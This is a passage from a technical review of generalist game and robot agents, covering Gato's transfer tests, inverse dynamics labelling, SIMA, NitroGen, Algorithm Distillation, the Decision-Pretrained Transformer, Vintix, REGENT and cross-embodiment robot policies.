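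Recording people removes the need to train specialists or define rewards. Pearce and colleagues got their data from the game's developer, which had logged ordinary players. Yue and colleagues had experienced players record their screens, keyboards and mice. In less than 1 per cent of these recordings, a person took over from a trained network that had got stuck. Those takeovers provide the kind of corrections that DAgger collects.

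The internet has many videos of people playing games, but they rarely include the players' key presses. A network called an inverse dynamics model can fill these in by predicting each action from the frames before and after it. This is easier than choosing an action, because the later frames show what the action did. For example, if the view swings left, the player probably moved the mouse left.

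Researchers train the inverse model on a small set of recordings with known actions, use it to label the actions in a large set of videos, and then train a policy to imitate those videos as if the labels were the real actions. *On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning* (2026) traces this method to VPT, a 2022 Minecraft agent that learned from paid players' recordings and online video.

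*D2E* (2025) used an inverse dynamics model to label YouTube videos of 20 games with the players' actions. The model learned from 267 hours of recorded play in 29 PC games, according to open-world-agents' *Generalist-IDM-1B*. The largest collection belongs to a company that builds agents for computer work, and Standard Intelligence's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* describes a model trained on part of it. *NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) avoided inferring actions by using videos in which an overlay shows the player's controller. *Cortex* (2026) notes that these labels are often wrongly described as the output of an inverse dynamics model.

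| Source | Amount of recorded behaviour | How the actions are known |
|---|---|---|
| Pearce and colleagues | 8.6 years (about 75,000 hours), one game | Logged by the game |
| Yue and colleagues | Over 8,300 hours, more than 40 games | Recorded from keyboard and mouse |
| *D2E* | 1,055 hours of online video, 20 games | Inferred |
| Magne and colleagues | 40,000 hours, over 1,000 games | Read from on-screen overlays |
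| Standard Intelligence | Part of an 11-million-hour collection of screen recordings | Inferred |

Hours of inferred actions are less useful than hours of recorded ones. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) notes that labelling errors are concentrated in unusual situations, where a network most needs correct examples. *Pixels to Keys* (Pillai, Prashnani and colleagues, 2026) points out that overall accuracy can hide these errors. If a player presses the jump key in 1 per cent of frames, a model that never predicts a jump is right about that key 99 per cent of the time, but a network trained on its labels would never learn to jump.

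Yue and colleagues tested whether such labels helped their 600-million-weight network. They first trained it on video with inferred actions, about ten times as much as they had recorded themselves, then fine-tuned it on their own recordings. This gave a substantially lower loss than training the same network on the recordings alone. But human judges did not significantly prefer its play. In the simple test games, it drove faster laps but was worse at shooting. The researchers suspect the unrelated videos taught it movements that looked out of place in the games they tested.

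## Whether training on some tasks helps with others

Extra video from other games made one of Yue and colleagues' networks faster at racing but worse at shooting. So training on one task can help or hinder another, and the case for a generalist depends a good deal on which happens more often. If practice at Pong and block stacking makes a third task easier to learn, a developer has a good reason to train one network on both. Otherwise, the shared network is mainly a convenient way to store skills.

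To tell these apart, researchers fine-tune the model on a task kept out of pretraining. They compare it with a network that starts untrained, to see whether pretraining helped at all, and with one pretrained only on closely related tasks, to see whether pretraining on a wider range of tasks helped.

### Gato's four held-out tasks

Reed and colleagues removed all data for four tasks from Gato's training set: swinging up a pole on a cart (from the Control Suite), an assembly task for the Meta-World arm, a DeepMind Lab level in which the player must collect green apples before a gold one, and the Atari game Boxing. They used the network with 364 million weights to save computation. They pretrained one copy on all the remaining data, one on data from the same domain as the held-out task, and one on text and images with no control data, and gave a fourth no pretraining.

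The researchers then trained each copy for 10,000 steps on demonstrations of the new task. They took the specialist's 2,000 best episodes, drew 1,000 at random, and drew smaller and smaller sets from those, down to a single episode. They repeated the draw three times.

| Held-out task | All data | Same domain only | Text and images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | Best | Second best | No better than no pretraining |
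| Assembly | Best | Close second | Worse than no pretraining |
| Collecting apples | No better than same domain only | Near the maximum score | Better than no pretraining |
| Boxing | Worse than no pretraining | Worse than no pretraining | Worse than no pretraining |

In *Gato's Generalisation*, Sourbut interpreted the results to mean that pretraining on closely related tasks speeds up fine-tuning, while unrelated pretraining has no effect or hinders it. That fits most of the table. But on the cart and the assembly task, pretraining on all the data worked better than pretraining on data from the same domain alone, so something from outside the domain helped.

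The benefit for the cart task most likely comes from other simulated physics. Gato's data includes over a million episodes of walking bodies and simulated arms, which obey much the same mechanics as a cart with a pole. Text and images are a less likely source, because pretraining on them alone didn't help with the cart and harmed performance on the assembly task. A copy pretrained on all the control data without text or images would have been a useful comparison.

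Sourbut also suggested a less interesting explanation for some gains. Training on almost any data may move randomly initialised weights into a range from which the model learns faster. If this "burn-in" mattered much here, pretraining on text and images should have helped with the cart task too, and it did not. Burn-in could still explain the gain on the apple level. Reed and colleagues prefer the explanation that DeepMind Lab's scenes look fairly natural, so features learned from captioned photographs are useful there.

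The apple level was probably a poor test of whether training on a wider range of tasks helps. Gato's data included 254 other DeepMind Lab levels, and the copy trained only on DeepMind Lab scored close to the maximum of 19, so other data could add little.

Reed and colleagues suspect that pretraining did not help with Boxing because the game's images look too different from the rest of the data. If so, the images must also look too different from those of other Atari games, since pretraining on those did not help either. They cite earlier research that found transfer between Atari games difficult because the games differ so much in visuals, controls and strategy.

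The researchers tested each network every 100 training steps with ten runs, averaged the scores over 50 runs at a time, and reported the highest average. Picking the highest of several noisy averages inflates the result. Choosing when to stop also took about 1,000 test runs, even for a network trained on a single demonstration. The scores therefore overstate what a network could do with only those few demonstrations, but the ranking of the four copies is probably sound because they all had the same advantage.

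Four tasks are also very few. Sourbut wanted more, including more than one Atari game and some tasks well outside the training domains.

### New blocks and a new colour order

Fine-tuning worked best on the robot, where the new tasks were also closest to the pretraining tasks. In one experiment, the full-size Gato trained on demonstrations with blocks whose shapes were missing from its pretraining data. It matched the expert with 10 episodes and surpassed it with 100 or 1,000. With 5,000, its performance fell slightly.

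However, the expert was a modest standard because, unlike Gato, it had apparently not trained on the test shapes. It was the agent that recorded the demonstrations, and the challenge it was built for excludes those shapes from training.

Reed and colleagues then fine-tuned Gato to stack a blue block on a green one. Every stacking episode in its pretraining data had shown a red block going onto a blue one. They used a 3D mouse to record 500 demonstrations of the new task, two hours and 45 minutes in all. After fine-tuning, Gato succeeded in 60 per cent of attempts on the real robot, while a network trained from scratch succeeded once in 200 attempts. That network consistently moved towards the blue block and occasionally placed it on the green one, but it almost never completed a stable stack.

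The gap is too large to be due to chance, so it is clear evidence of transfer, but it doesn't show that training on many different tasks helped. Gato had already trained on about 15,000 real and 387,000 simulated episodes of stacking, and a network trained only on those episodes might have done just as well. Reed and colleagues also added some simulated demonstrations of the new task to Gato's fine-tuning data, and the network trained from scratch may not have had these demonstrations.

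Reed and colleagues did run the missing comparison in simulation, using unfamiliar shapes and the 364-million-weight network. The copy pretrained only on stacking did best overall. It matched a strong baseline trained by offline reinforcement learning after one fine-tuning episode, and outperformed it with more episodes. A copy pretrained only on Control Suite data also beat the copy pretrained on all the data, both before fine-tuning and after a lot of it. The researchers took this as a sign that Gato may not use what it learned from text when it adapts to robot tasks.

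### Five Atari games kept back

Boxing is only one game, and Lee and colleagues' decision transformers did better on new Atari games. They pretrained the models on 41 games and held out five: Alien, Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Space Invaders and Star Gunner. They then fine-tuned a separate copy for each held-out game on 1 per cent of its recordings, or about 500,000 steps, which mixed good and bad play.

The decision transformer did better in all five games than conservative Q-learning and three methods that first learn a representation of the screen and then clone the recorded actions. All five methods were pretrained on the same 41 games, and all beat a network that learned the new game from scratch.

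That last network used conservative Q-learning. Lee and colleagues did not train a decision transformer from scratch on the new games, so it is unclear how much of the pretrained transformer's lead came from training on the other 41 games and how much came from using a better method. The only like-for-like comparison is between conservative Q-learning with and without pretraining. The pretrained version did better, but conservative Q-learning performed poorly throughout these experiments.

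The same gap affects the finding that larger decision transformers did better on the new games. Larger networks may transfer more, or they may simply learn more from 500,000 steps of any game. Telling which is true would require training networks of each size from scratch on the new games. Gato's robot results have the same problem, since the researchers compared three sizes after fine-tuning but did not train each size from scratch.

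The results for Boxing and for the five games are compatible because the experiments differed. Reed and colleagues compared pretrained networks with an untrained one of the same design and found no benefit from pretraining. Lee and colleagues tested different games, used far more data than a handful of demonstrations, and compared against a weaker baseline.

### A folder of specialists

Sceptics concluded from Gato's results in 2022 that it was no more useful than a folder of the specialists it imitated, with a short script to load the right one for each task. On familiar tasks the folder would usually do better, because most of the specialists outscore Gato. A new task would require fine-tuning a network in either case. Prompting Gato with a demonstration would then amount to choosing which specialist to load. The folder would also take less compute, because it avoids training Gato, which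 took about four days on a 16-by-16 block of Google's TPU chips after the specialists had been trained.

If this is right, beating an untrained network is too easy a test. A fair test would compare Gato with the specialist closest to the new task, fine-tuned on the same demonstrations. Such specialists can be very small. Sourbut estimated that the best-known Atari DQN has little more than a million weights, about a thousandth of Gato's count, and it chooses each move based on only four frames. An option between these two is to pretrain one network on only a few related tasks. The simulated stacking results favour this approach.

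Gato's defenders replied that keeping the original specialist agents is often impossible. People delete old specialists or decline to share them, and some specialists need information that is unavailable where the imitating model has to run. The scripted BabyAI bot uses such extra information, and an agent trained in a simulator may rely on exact block positions, which a real robot's cameras do not supply. Much useful behaviour also comes from people. For example, a person demonstrated how to put a blue block on a green one, so there was no specialist agent to keep for that skill.

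These are good reasons to copy behaviour into a network, but they aren't reasons to prefer one network over several. A developer who has only recordings could train a separate clone on each set of recordings and put the clones in the folder.

A more serious reply is that Gato was small by the standards of language models, and transfer between distant tasks might appear in larger networks trained on more tasks. A collection of separate specialist networks would then be the worse option, because training one does not improve the others. Sceptics could accept that transfer might grow with scale and still doubt that Gato's approach would be worthwhile, because the same computation might achieve more in a network trained only on relevant tasks.

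An experiment could decide between these views. It would need several dozen held-out tasks, some close to the training tasks and some far from them. For each task, researchers would fine-tune four models on the same demonstrations with the same amount of computation: a network pretrained on everything, a network of the same size pretrained only on related tasks, the specialist trained on the most similar task, and an untrained network. They would then repeat the comparison with larger networks.

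If Gato only stores skills, the nearest specialist or the network pretrained on related tasks should do at least as well as the network pretrained on everything, at every size. If training on many tasks produces general skill, the network pretrained on everything should start to outperform the other two as it grows, especially on tasks that aren't closely related to any it was trained on.

Reed and colleagues ran a small part of this experiment, at one model size, and did not include the nearest specialist. Pretraining on everything did better than the alternatives on the cart and assembly tasks, about the same on the apple level, and worse on Boxing and simulated stacking. So the claim that Gato adds nothing to a folder of specialists is a little too strong. The evidence for training on everything is still weak, because other physics tasks could account for both improvements.

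### Agents that learned from people's play

Later game agents provide larger tests. Most of them learned from people, so their developers had no ready-made specialists to put in a folder.

*Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues, 2024) describes SIMA, a Google DeepMind agent that follows written instructions in 3D games. It takes the screen image as input, controls the keyboard and mouse, and was trained mainly to imitate human players. Most of its tasks, such as going to a spaceship or collecting raspberries, take less than about ten seconds. The training data came from commercial games, including *Valheim* and *No Man's Sky*, and from environments built for research.

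For each of seven environments, the researchers also trained a specialist of the same design on that environment's data alone. The shared agent did better than the specialists in all seven, by 67 per cent on average. If a specialist carried out 30 per cent of its instructions correctly, a lead of that size would mean 50 per cent for the shared agent. Using the matching specialist for each game would therefore give worse results than using the single network, even on familiar games, whereas Gato's teachers were not worse than Gato on the tasks it was trained on.

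It is less certain how much better the shared agent is than the specialists than that it is better. Abi Raad and colleagues trained each specialist only once, and most specialists trained for 1.2 million steps, the same as the shared agent. A specialist with data from one game repeats that data many more times in those steps, so it may overfit. To guard against this in *Goat Simulator 3*, for which they had little data, they used the specialist's best version from any point in training, but they did not do this for the other environments.

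*Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* also tested agents, without any fine-tuning, in an environment left out of their training. These agents almost always beat a version of SIMA that received no instructions, and in some environments they matched or beat the specialist. But the parts of the network that process images had sometimes trained on pictures from the left-out environment. Those parts had never trained on *Goat Simulator 3*, which makes it a clean test. The agent did about as well there as the specialist, though the specialist had so little data that it was not hard to match.

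Even where the agent that had never trained on a game scored about the same as that game's specialist, the two were good at different things. The untrained agent could walk down a hill or grab an object of a given colour, because these actions work much the same way in many games. The specialist was better at actions peculiar to its own game and worse at the common ones.

SIMA is good evidence that training transfers between related tasks. Its environments all show a 3D world from the player's position or just behind, and all use the same controls. Its performance was still modest. On a selection of tasks in *No Man's Sky*, SIMA succeeded 34 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for experienced players.

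Pretraining on internet images helped SIMA more clearly than it helped Gato. When the researchers replaced SIMA's pretrained vision components with one trained from scratch, scores fell overall, and the difference was statistically significant in four of the seven environments. This makes sense if transfer depends on how similar the pretraining data is to the task. SIMA's games are full of recognisable objects that its instructions name, whereas the joint readings Gato receives when controlling a cart have little in common with captioned photographs.

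Its successor, described in *SIMA 2* (2025), relies on this kind of knowledge much more heavily. It is built from Gemini Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models for text and images. The SIMA team fine-tuned the model on a mixture of gameplay and Gemini's ordinary training data, which preserved its ability to reason and hold a conversation. The agent writes its key presses and mouse movements as text, and software turns them into commands.

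The SIMA 2 team trained the agent on seven commercial games and three research environments, then tested it on two games held out of training. These were *ASKA*, a Viking survival game released in 2024, and Minecraft, where the team used 50 tasks with 15 starting conditions each. The team reports that the agent generalised robustly to unseen environments and performed much better than the first SIMA.

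That improvement is weak evidence of transfer between games, because the new agent also had everything Gemini had learned. The team chose Minecraft partly to see how far Gemini's existing knowledge of the game would help. *ASKA* is a better test of unfamiliar surroundings, but gathering, crafting and building are common in the training games too. Measuring what those games contributed would require fine-tuning copies of Gemini on fewer of them and comparing the results in *ASKA*.

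SIMA 2 can also improve in a new world without demonstrations from a specialist agent or a human player. It practises tasks that one Gemini model sets and another scores, so it learns from its own experience as well as by copying.

Magne and colleagues ran the comparison that Lee and colleagues left out. They trained their model, NitroGen, by behaviour cloning on online video. It takes no instructions and produces 16 actions at a time from a single frame. They kept one game out of pretraining, fine-tuned the model on a limited amount of play from that game, and trained a copy from scratch with the same data and computation. They did this for a roguelike (a game with randomly generated levels) viewed from above at an angle, and for a 3D action role-playing game.

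Pretraining raised the task completion rate by an average of 10 per cent in the roguelike and 25 per cent in the role-playing game. With 30 hours of data from the role-playing game, the gain was 52 per cent for combat, 25 per cent for navigation and 5 per cent for tasks specific to that game. These are relative gains, so 52 per cent could mean a rise from 40 to 61 per cent of tasks or from 4 to 6 per cent. Gato's relative advantage at stacking blue on green would be 11,900 per cent, because the network trained from scratch almost never succeeded.

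Action role-playing games make up about 35 per cent of NitroGen's training hours, more than any other genre, and the roguelike's look and rules are less common in the data. Magne and colleagues think this explains the difference between the two games. Combat and navigation also work similarly across many games, so the results again fit the view that the benefit comes from related practice. A copy of the model pretrained only on action role-playing games might have gained just as much.

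The samples may also have been small. In the main evaluation, the model had five attempts at each of three tasks per game, and people judged whether it succeeded. If the fine-tuning tests were similar, a few lucky attempts could explain part of the gain.

The tests on left-out environments in the first SIMA study and NitroGen's fine-tuning tests are evidence that training on some games helps with related ones. Neither set of tests compared networks of different sizes, so they don't show whether very different tasks begin to help one another as networks grow.

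### Predicting consequences instead of copying actions

So far the shared network has mostly transferred a policy. In *A Generalist Dynamics Model for Control*, Schubert, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested whether a network generalises better when it predicts what will happen. They used Gato's architecture but trained it to predict observations and rewards as well as actions.

Given the history and the latest observation, the network could then predict an expert's next action, as Gato does. If the software also supplied a proposed action, the same weights predicted the next observation and reward, so the network also worked as a dynamics model.

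A dynamics model needs a planner to choose actions. Schubert and colleagues used a very simple one that makes up K random sequences of N actions and has the network predict their rewards. For sequence i, the predicted total is

r̂ₜ(i) + r̂ₜ₊₁(i) + … + r̂ₜ₊ₙ₋₁(i), with n = N.

The software picks the sequence with the highest predicted total, carries out only its first action, and plans again from the new observation. If three sequences had predicted totals of 4, 7 and 5, the software would carry out the first action of the sequence with the total of 7.

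The researchers trained the network on recordings of up to 10,000 simulated bodies, each a different chain of limbs with 4 to 20 joint movements to control. They tested it on ten new bodies without fine-tuning. The largest version, with 362 million weights, reached about half of the best possible return when used as a dynamics model. The same weights showed no significant generalisation when used as a cloned policy, even though the policy started each episode with a record of optimal behaviour on that body and the dynamics model did not.

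A network of the same design that cloned an expert on a single body reached about 80 per cent of the best score, so poor recordings or too small a network cannot explain the policy's failure. Schubert and colleagues suggest that the right behaviour varies more from body to body than the physics does. Joints and gravity work the same way for all bodies, but some bodies should walk like a centipede and others should roll, so copying what worked for similar bodies can go badly wrong. They also think trying random actions makes the planner less likely to get stuck repeating one mistake.

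A collection of separate policies could not generalise in this way, because a policy does not explicitly predict how an unfamiliar body will move. But the training bodies densely covered the range of possible bodies, and the test bodies came from the same family. In another experiment, with only 80 varied training environments, the network did not generalise to the cart and pole without fine-tuning.

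Pretraining on 80 environments helped with the cart and pole after fine-tuning, even though none of them closely resembled it. The pretrained dynamics model needed 100 to 1,000 times less data than the same transformer trained from scratch. Adding carts with two and three poles to the pretraining data improved the result further.

A simple network with about 400,000 weights was a stronger baseline than the from-scratch transformer, since transformers learn slowly from small datasets. The simple network beat the pretrained model when both had only ten episodes. Between roughly 100 and 1,000 episodes, the pretrained model was the best dynamics model the researchers could train, and it needed almost 100 times less data than the simple network. However, an existing reinforcement-learning method that learns a policy directly can master the cart and pole in about 200 episodes, fewer than the pretrained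 model needed to reach expert performance.

Planning also made the system slow. The version with 77 million weights produced about 500 tokens a second on one processor core. In extreme cases a single decision could take tens of seconds, which is far too slow to control Gato's robot arm.

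## Learning a new task from the prompt alone

To fine-tune a network for a new task, somebody has to collect data, retrain the network and decide when to stop. In-context learning leaves the weights unchanged, so the network has to adapt using only what is in its input. If the input contains demonstrations, somebody still has to record them. In-context reinforcement learning is even harder, because the network starts with an empty input. It has to improve its play as the input fills up with its own observations, actions and rewards.

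Gato showed little sign of either ability. Reed and colleagues report that in early tests in new environments, Gato did not do significantly better with a prompt than without one. They attribute this to its context window of 1,024 tokens, which is often too short to hold an informative part of a demonstration.

The way Gato was trained may matter as much. Its training prompts always came from tasks that it was also learning in its weights, so it could lower its loss by using the prompt to recognise the task, without having to learn the task from the prompt. In *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) suggest the related reason that recordings of specialists that have finished training contain no learning to imitate, and that even when recordings do include learning, a context window shorter than an episode is too short to show it.

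### Copying a learner instead of an expert

In Algorithm Distillation, researchers first train a separate reinforcement-learning agent from scratch on each of many tasks. They save everything each agent does, in order, from its first random attempts to mastery. They then train one transformer to predict each recorded action from the history before it, which spans several episodes and includes the rewards. The loss is the one used in behaviour cloning, summed over every step of every history. Finally, they freeze the weights and let the transformer act in a new task, starting with an empty input.

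A learning agent tends to play a little better in each episode than in the last. To predict the agent's next action, the transformer has to infer from the history how well the agent was playing and how it will improve next. When the transformer is in control, it improves its own play in the same way.

Suppose the tasks are slot machines with two arms, A and B, and the learner follows the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule. A common version gives each arm a score,

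average payout + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the number of pulls so far and n is the number of pulls of that arm. The learner pulls the arm with the higher score, so the second term favours arms it has rarely tried. Say it has pulled A three times and won twice, and has pulled B once and lost. A scores 0.67 + 0.96 = 1.63 and B scores 0 + 1.67 = 1.67, so the learner tries B again. If B loses again, A leads by 1.70 to 1.27 and the learner returns to A.

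A transformer trained on enough of these histories would predict the same pulls without being given the formula. On a new machine, it would explore in the same pattern and usually find the better arm. If it were trained only on experts who already knew the better arm, each recording would contain one arm repeated. The transformer would then pick an arm at random and stay with it however badly it paid, which is the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues described. Algorithm Distillation avoids this because the learner being imitated had no more information about the machine than the transformer has.

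Laskin and colleagues tested this on machines with ten arms. The rewards were mostly on odd-numbered arms during training and mostly on even-numbered arms in the test. The distilled learner did nearly as well as UCB itself, while the model trained to copy experts did poorly.

In another test, an agent had to find an invisible key and then an invisible door in a dark 9-by-9 room. The key and door can be arranged in 81² = 6,561 ways, and training covered fewer than 2,000 of them. The transformer came close to optimal play on mostly unseen arrangements.

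The transformer also needed less experience to learn than the agents it had copied, though those agents ended up slightly better. It needed less partly because the original algorithm ran 100 agents in parallel, while the transformer learned from the history of each one separately. In another test, the researchers kept only every tenth episode of a single agent's history, so the recorded improvement was about ten times as fast. The transformer again learned faster than the original algorithm.

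Signs of in-context learning appeared once the context window was about as long as an episode, and near-optimal learning needed a window of two to four episodes. Episodes in the key-and-door task last 50 steps. Gato's window holds fewer than 50 steps of Atari, and its recorded Atari episodes average several hundred steps.

### Predicting the best action

The Decision-Pretrained Transformer is trained without learning histories. In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) built each training example from three parts: a situation in a task, the best action in that situation, and a set of interactions with the same task, which may come from random play. The network learns to predict the best action from the other two parts, using the same loss as behaviour cloning. In simple tasks, researchers can calculate the best action. Otherwise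 a trained specialist can supply it, and in one grid task this worked about as well as using calculated actions.

In a new task, D starts empty. The network assigns a probability to each action, and the software samples an action and adds the result to D.

Suppose there are only two types of slot machine, equally common. On one type, A pays out 80 per cent of the time and B 20 per cent, and on the other it is the reverse. The network starts by giving each arm 50 per cent. If it samples A and loses, the probability that A is the better arm is

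(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 20 per cent.

A well-trained network gives A a probability of 20 per cent, because A was the right answer in 20 per cent of the training examples with that record. It therefore samples B 80 per cent of the time. If it pulls B and wins, the probability for A falls to 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.64), or about 6 per cent.

This is equivalent to posterior sampling, which draws a task from those that fit the evidence, in proportion to their probability, and acts as if it were the real one. Although nobody trained the network to explore, it does so while the evidence fits several tasks, and explores less as the evidence rules them out.

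The researchers proved that the match is exact under three conditions. The network must fit its training distribution perfectly. In tasks with several steps, it must also take account of the earlier steps of the current episode, which the tested version did only approximately. The actions in D must depend only on what the agent had observed so far, not on inside knowledge of the task.

For tasks with S states, A actions and H steps per episode, the total return lost over K episodes is then at most about

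C × H^(3/2) × S × √(AK),

ignoring logarithmic factors. The loss per episode therefore shrinks as 1/√K. C is a limit on how many times more likely any task is in the test than in training. If a test task could never have occurred in training, no finite C exists and the guarantee disappears.

The Decision-Pretrained Transformer learned to find a hidden goal in a dark room, training on 80 goal positions with 20 held out. Given random interactions with an average return of 1.1, it achieved a return of 61.5. When it started without any interactions, it solved the held-out tasks faster on average than Algorithm Distillation. But the held-out tasks, like the key-and-door task, differ from the training tasks only in where things are.

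### From hidden goals to robots

Both methods are forms of imitation, so researchers can apply them to a Gato-like collection of tasks. Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2025), in *Vintix*, used Algorithm Distillation on 87 tasks from four domains: walking bodies, a robot arm, robot hands and simulated industrial processes. Because real learning histories are expensive to collect, they made artificial ones by adding noise to a finished specialist's actions:

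recorded action = (1 − ε) × specialist's action + ε × random action.

Each recorded action is a weighted average of the specialist's action and a random one. The weight on the random action, ε, falls from 1 to 0 over the course of each recording. For example, if the specialist's action is 0.6, the random action is −0.4 and ε is 0.5, the recorded action is 0.1. Performance improves during the recording because the random action gets less weight, not because a learner is discovering how to improve.

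For Vintix II, Polubarov and colleagues switched to the Decision-Pretrained Transformer. They increased the network from 300 million weights to 928 million, expanded the training set to 209 tasks in ten domains, and held out 46 tasks. They tested the network with an empty input and with 2,500 steps of a specialist's play as input.

| Model | Unseen tasks | Input at the start | Score relative to the specialist |
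|---|---|---|---|
| Vintix | Familiar bodies with changed gravity or viscosity, industrial processes with new settings | Empty | Near 100% |
| Vintix | New tasks for the robot arm and hands | Empty | 47% and 31% in two successful examples, random or worse in two failures |
| Vintix II | Driving | Demonstrations | 102% |
| Vintix II | ControlGym (control of simulated physical systems) | Demonstrations | 100% |
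| Vintix II | SinerGym and CityLearn (energy use in buildings) | Demonstrations | 92% and 78% |

In eight of the ten domains, Vintix II did about as well with an empty input as with demonstrations. Demonstrations helped in the other two, the robot arm and the robot hands, where the held-out tasks require different manipulations. On the held-out arm tasks, Vintix II outscored the first Vintix by 63 per cent when both had demonstrations. So these networks can often adjust to a variation by trial and error, but they depend on demonstrations when the task requires a new skill.

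The training data may be partly responsible. The noisy specialists had already learned the task, so their actions reveal information about it, which breaks one of the conditions for exact posterior sampling. A network that has learned to infer the task from the actions in its input will get useful information from the actions in a demonstration but none from its own early guesses.

The researchers found that the network's choice of actions narrowed as its input grew from nothing to 500 steps of demonstrations. They consider this consistent with posterior sampling, but it is weak evidence for it, because almost any network that uses demonstrations would narrow its choices as it received more of them.

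### Looking up similar moments

A network with a short window can also work from a few relevant moments instead of a whole demonstration. In *REGENT*, Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2024) first tried this without any training on other tasks. At each step, their software found the moment in the demonstrations most like the current one and repeated the action taken there. On unseen arm tasks and Atari games, this simple method outperformed Gallouédec and colleagues' open Gato-like model, even after that model was fine-tuned on demonstrations of the new task. The method is therefore an important baseline for any claim of in-context learning.

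REGENT itself adds a transformer trained on 145 tasks. Its input contains the 19 most similar moments and the actions that followed them. For games, the final policy mixes the copied action with the network's prediction:

π = e^(−10d) × π(copy) + (1 − e^(−10d)) × π(network),

where d is the distance to the most similar moment, on a scale from 0 to 1. At d = 0.05, the copied action gets 61 per cent of the weight, and at d = 0.3 it gets 5 per cent.

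REGENT consistently did better than plain copying in the new arm tasks and in three new Atari games. It struggled with two unfamiliar walking bodies and with *Space Invaders* and *Star Gunner*, whose episodes are about ten times as long as Pong's. When the copied action was left out of the mixture, it performed like a random agent in unseen environments. The transformer had apparently learned to correct an action found by the search, which is much easier than working out a new task.

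Sridhar and colleagues also gave the older Gato-like model the same retrieved moments without training it to use them. It improved, but stayed well behind REGENT. This suggests Gato would have needed different training as well as a longer window. Vintix II, which does no search, scored 8.2 per cent higher than REGENT on five unseen arm tasks, so a suitably trained transformer can imitate new demonstrations by itself.

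### When one learning procedure fits several tasks

He, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *One for All*, offer a possible reason why in-context learning works across some tasks and fails on others. They studied how a transformer can estimate the value of a situation, meaning the discounted return that a fixed policy would collect from there. In their construction, each layer updates the estimate v(s) by

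v(s) ← v(s) + α × Σ bⱼ × κ(sⱼ, s), with bⱼ = rⱼ + γv(sⱼ₊₁) − v(sⱼ).

Here bⱼ is the error in the estimate for situation sⱼ, given the reward rⱼ and the discounted value of the next situation, and α is the step size. The function κ(x, y) = exp(x·y/δ) measures how similar two situations are. If α is 0.1 and a situation turns out to be worth 1 more than expected, the estimate for another situation with a similarity of 0.5 to it rises by 0.05.

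The same weights can therefore estimate values in any task where a single measure of similarity works. The researchers tuned the network on one robot-arm task at a time and tested it on others. It transferred well among four tasks: placing an object, placing it past a wall, putting it on a shelf and sliding a plate. It failed to transfer to pressing a button, which needed a very different δ.

The experiment shows that fixed weights can contain a learning procedure that works for several tasks. The researchers set the attention weights by hand and trained only the step sizes, so the result does not show that ordinary training would find such a procedure. The network estimated values but never chose an action.

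### Demonstrations for language models

Large language models provide another test of whether a longer window is enough. *LMAct* (Ruoss, Pardo and colleagues, 2024) tested eight models of the time, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, with inputs of up to a million tokens. The input held up to 512 complete demonstrations, depending on the model and the task. The tasks were tic-tac-toe, chess, crosswords, a grid world, the Atari game *Phoenix* and making a simulated cheetah run. The demonstrations for the last two came from Gato's training data.

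Extra demonstrations usually made little difference, although some models improved steadily on a few tasks. The model o1 nearly solved the crosswords whether it had few demonstrations or many. In chess, the models almost always lost to a very weak version of Stockfish. No model beat random play at *Phoenix*, because they tended to repeat the same action, and holding down the fire button produces only one shot.

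Ruoss and colleagues also had the models replay an episode whose demonstration was in the input, and all but o1-mini did well. The models could therefore find and copy the right action, but more examples rarely improved their performance on new episodes.

Those results are from 2024, and language models have since become much better at learning during a task, as their near-perfect scores on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 show. The evidence for networks trained on specialists' recordings is much narrower. These networks can find new goals, adjust to changed physics and imitate some new skills from demonstrations, but all the tests of these abilities used kinds of environment already in their training data.

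## One policy for many robots

Most tests of in-context learning took place in simulators, where researchers can restart a task instantly and record as much behaviour as their computers can generate. Real robots are a harder test of a shared policy because their bodies differ, recordings take a long time to collect, and mistakes have physical consequences.

Yang and colleagues point out that recordings of different robots cutting an apple, and videos of people doing it, have the cutting and the apple in common. But a developer cannot easily pool them, because the observations and actions differ from one body to another.

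Robot data is also scarce. Collecting the demonstrations for Google DeepMind's RT-2 model took 13 robots 17 months in an office kitchen (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, *RT-2*, 2023).

Practice is also laborious. Zhu notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) that the real world may offer neither easy, repeatable attempts nor an accurate simulator. After a robot puts an apple in a bowl, for example, someone has to take it out before the next attempt. Bousmalis, Vezzani and colleagues also warn in *RoboCat* (2023) that a skill transferred from one arm to another can produce unwanted movements.

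### Fitting different bodies into one network

RoboCat, which Google DeepMind built on Gato's design, can output as many action values as each arm needs because its token sequences can vary in length. It outputs 5 or 7 values for the arms in its main training data, and 14 for an arm with a three-fingered hand that appeared only in fine-tuning. The robots don't need a common action format, but the network has to learn what each value controls on each arm.

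A shared action space describes the movement of the robot's hand and leaves out the joints. In *Open X-Embodiment*, O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues (2023) used seven numbers: three for the hand's position, three for its rotation and one for how far the gripper is open. They rescaled the actions in each dataset, so an output of 0.5 might move a small arm's hand by 2 centimetres and a large arm's by 5. They did not align the coordinate systems, and the numbers stand for positions in some datasets and velocities in others. The same seven numbers can therefore cause very different movements, and the network has to infer from the camera image which robot it is controlling.

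Padding suits collections that mix one-armed and two-armed robots. Every action has room for the most numbers any robot needs, and robots that need fewer set the rest to zero. If a two-armed robot needs 14 numbers, a one-armed robot might use the first 7.

Other developers give each robot its own output head on top of a shared network, much as Vintix II does for each group of tasks. *Cross-Embodiment Transfer via Behavior-Aligned Representations* (Sridhar, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the existing approaches.

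### Training on its own practice

RoboCat has 1.18 billion weights, like the largest Gato, and takes a picture of the finished task as its goal. Its training data covers 240 tasks. Specialists trained by reinforcement learning supplied much of the simulated data, and people controlling the arms remotely supplied most of the demonstrations on real robots.

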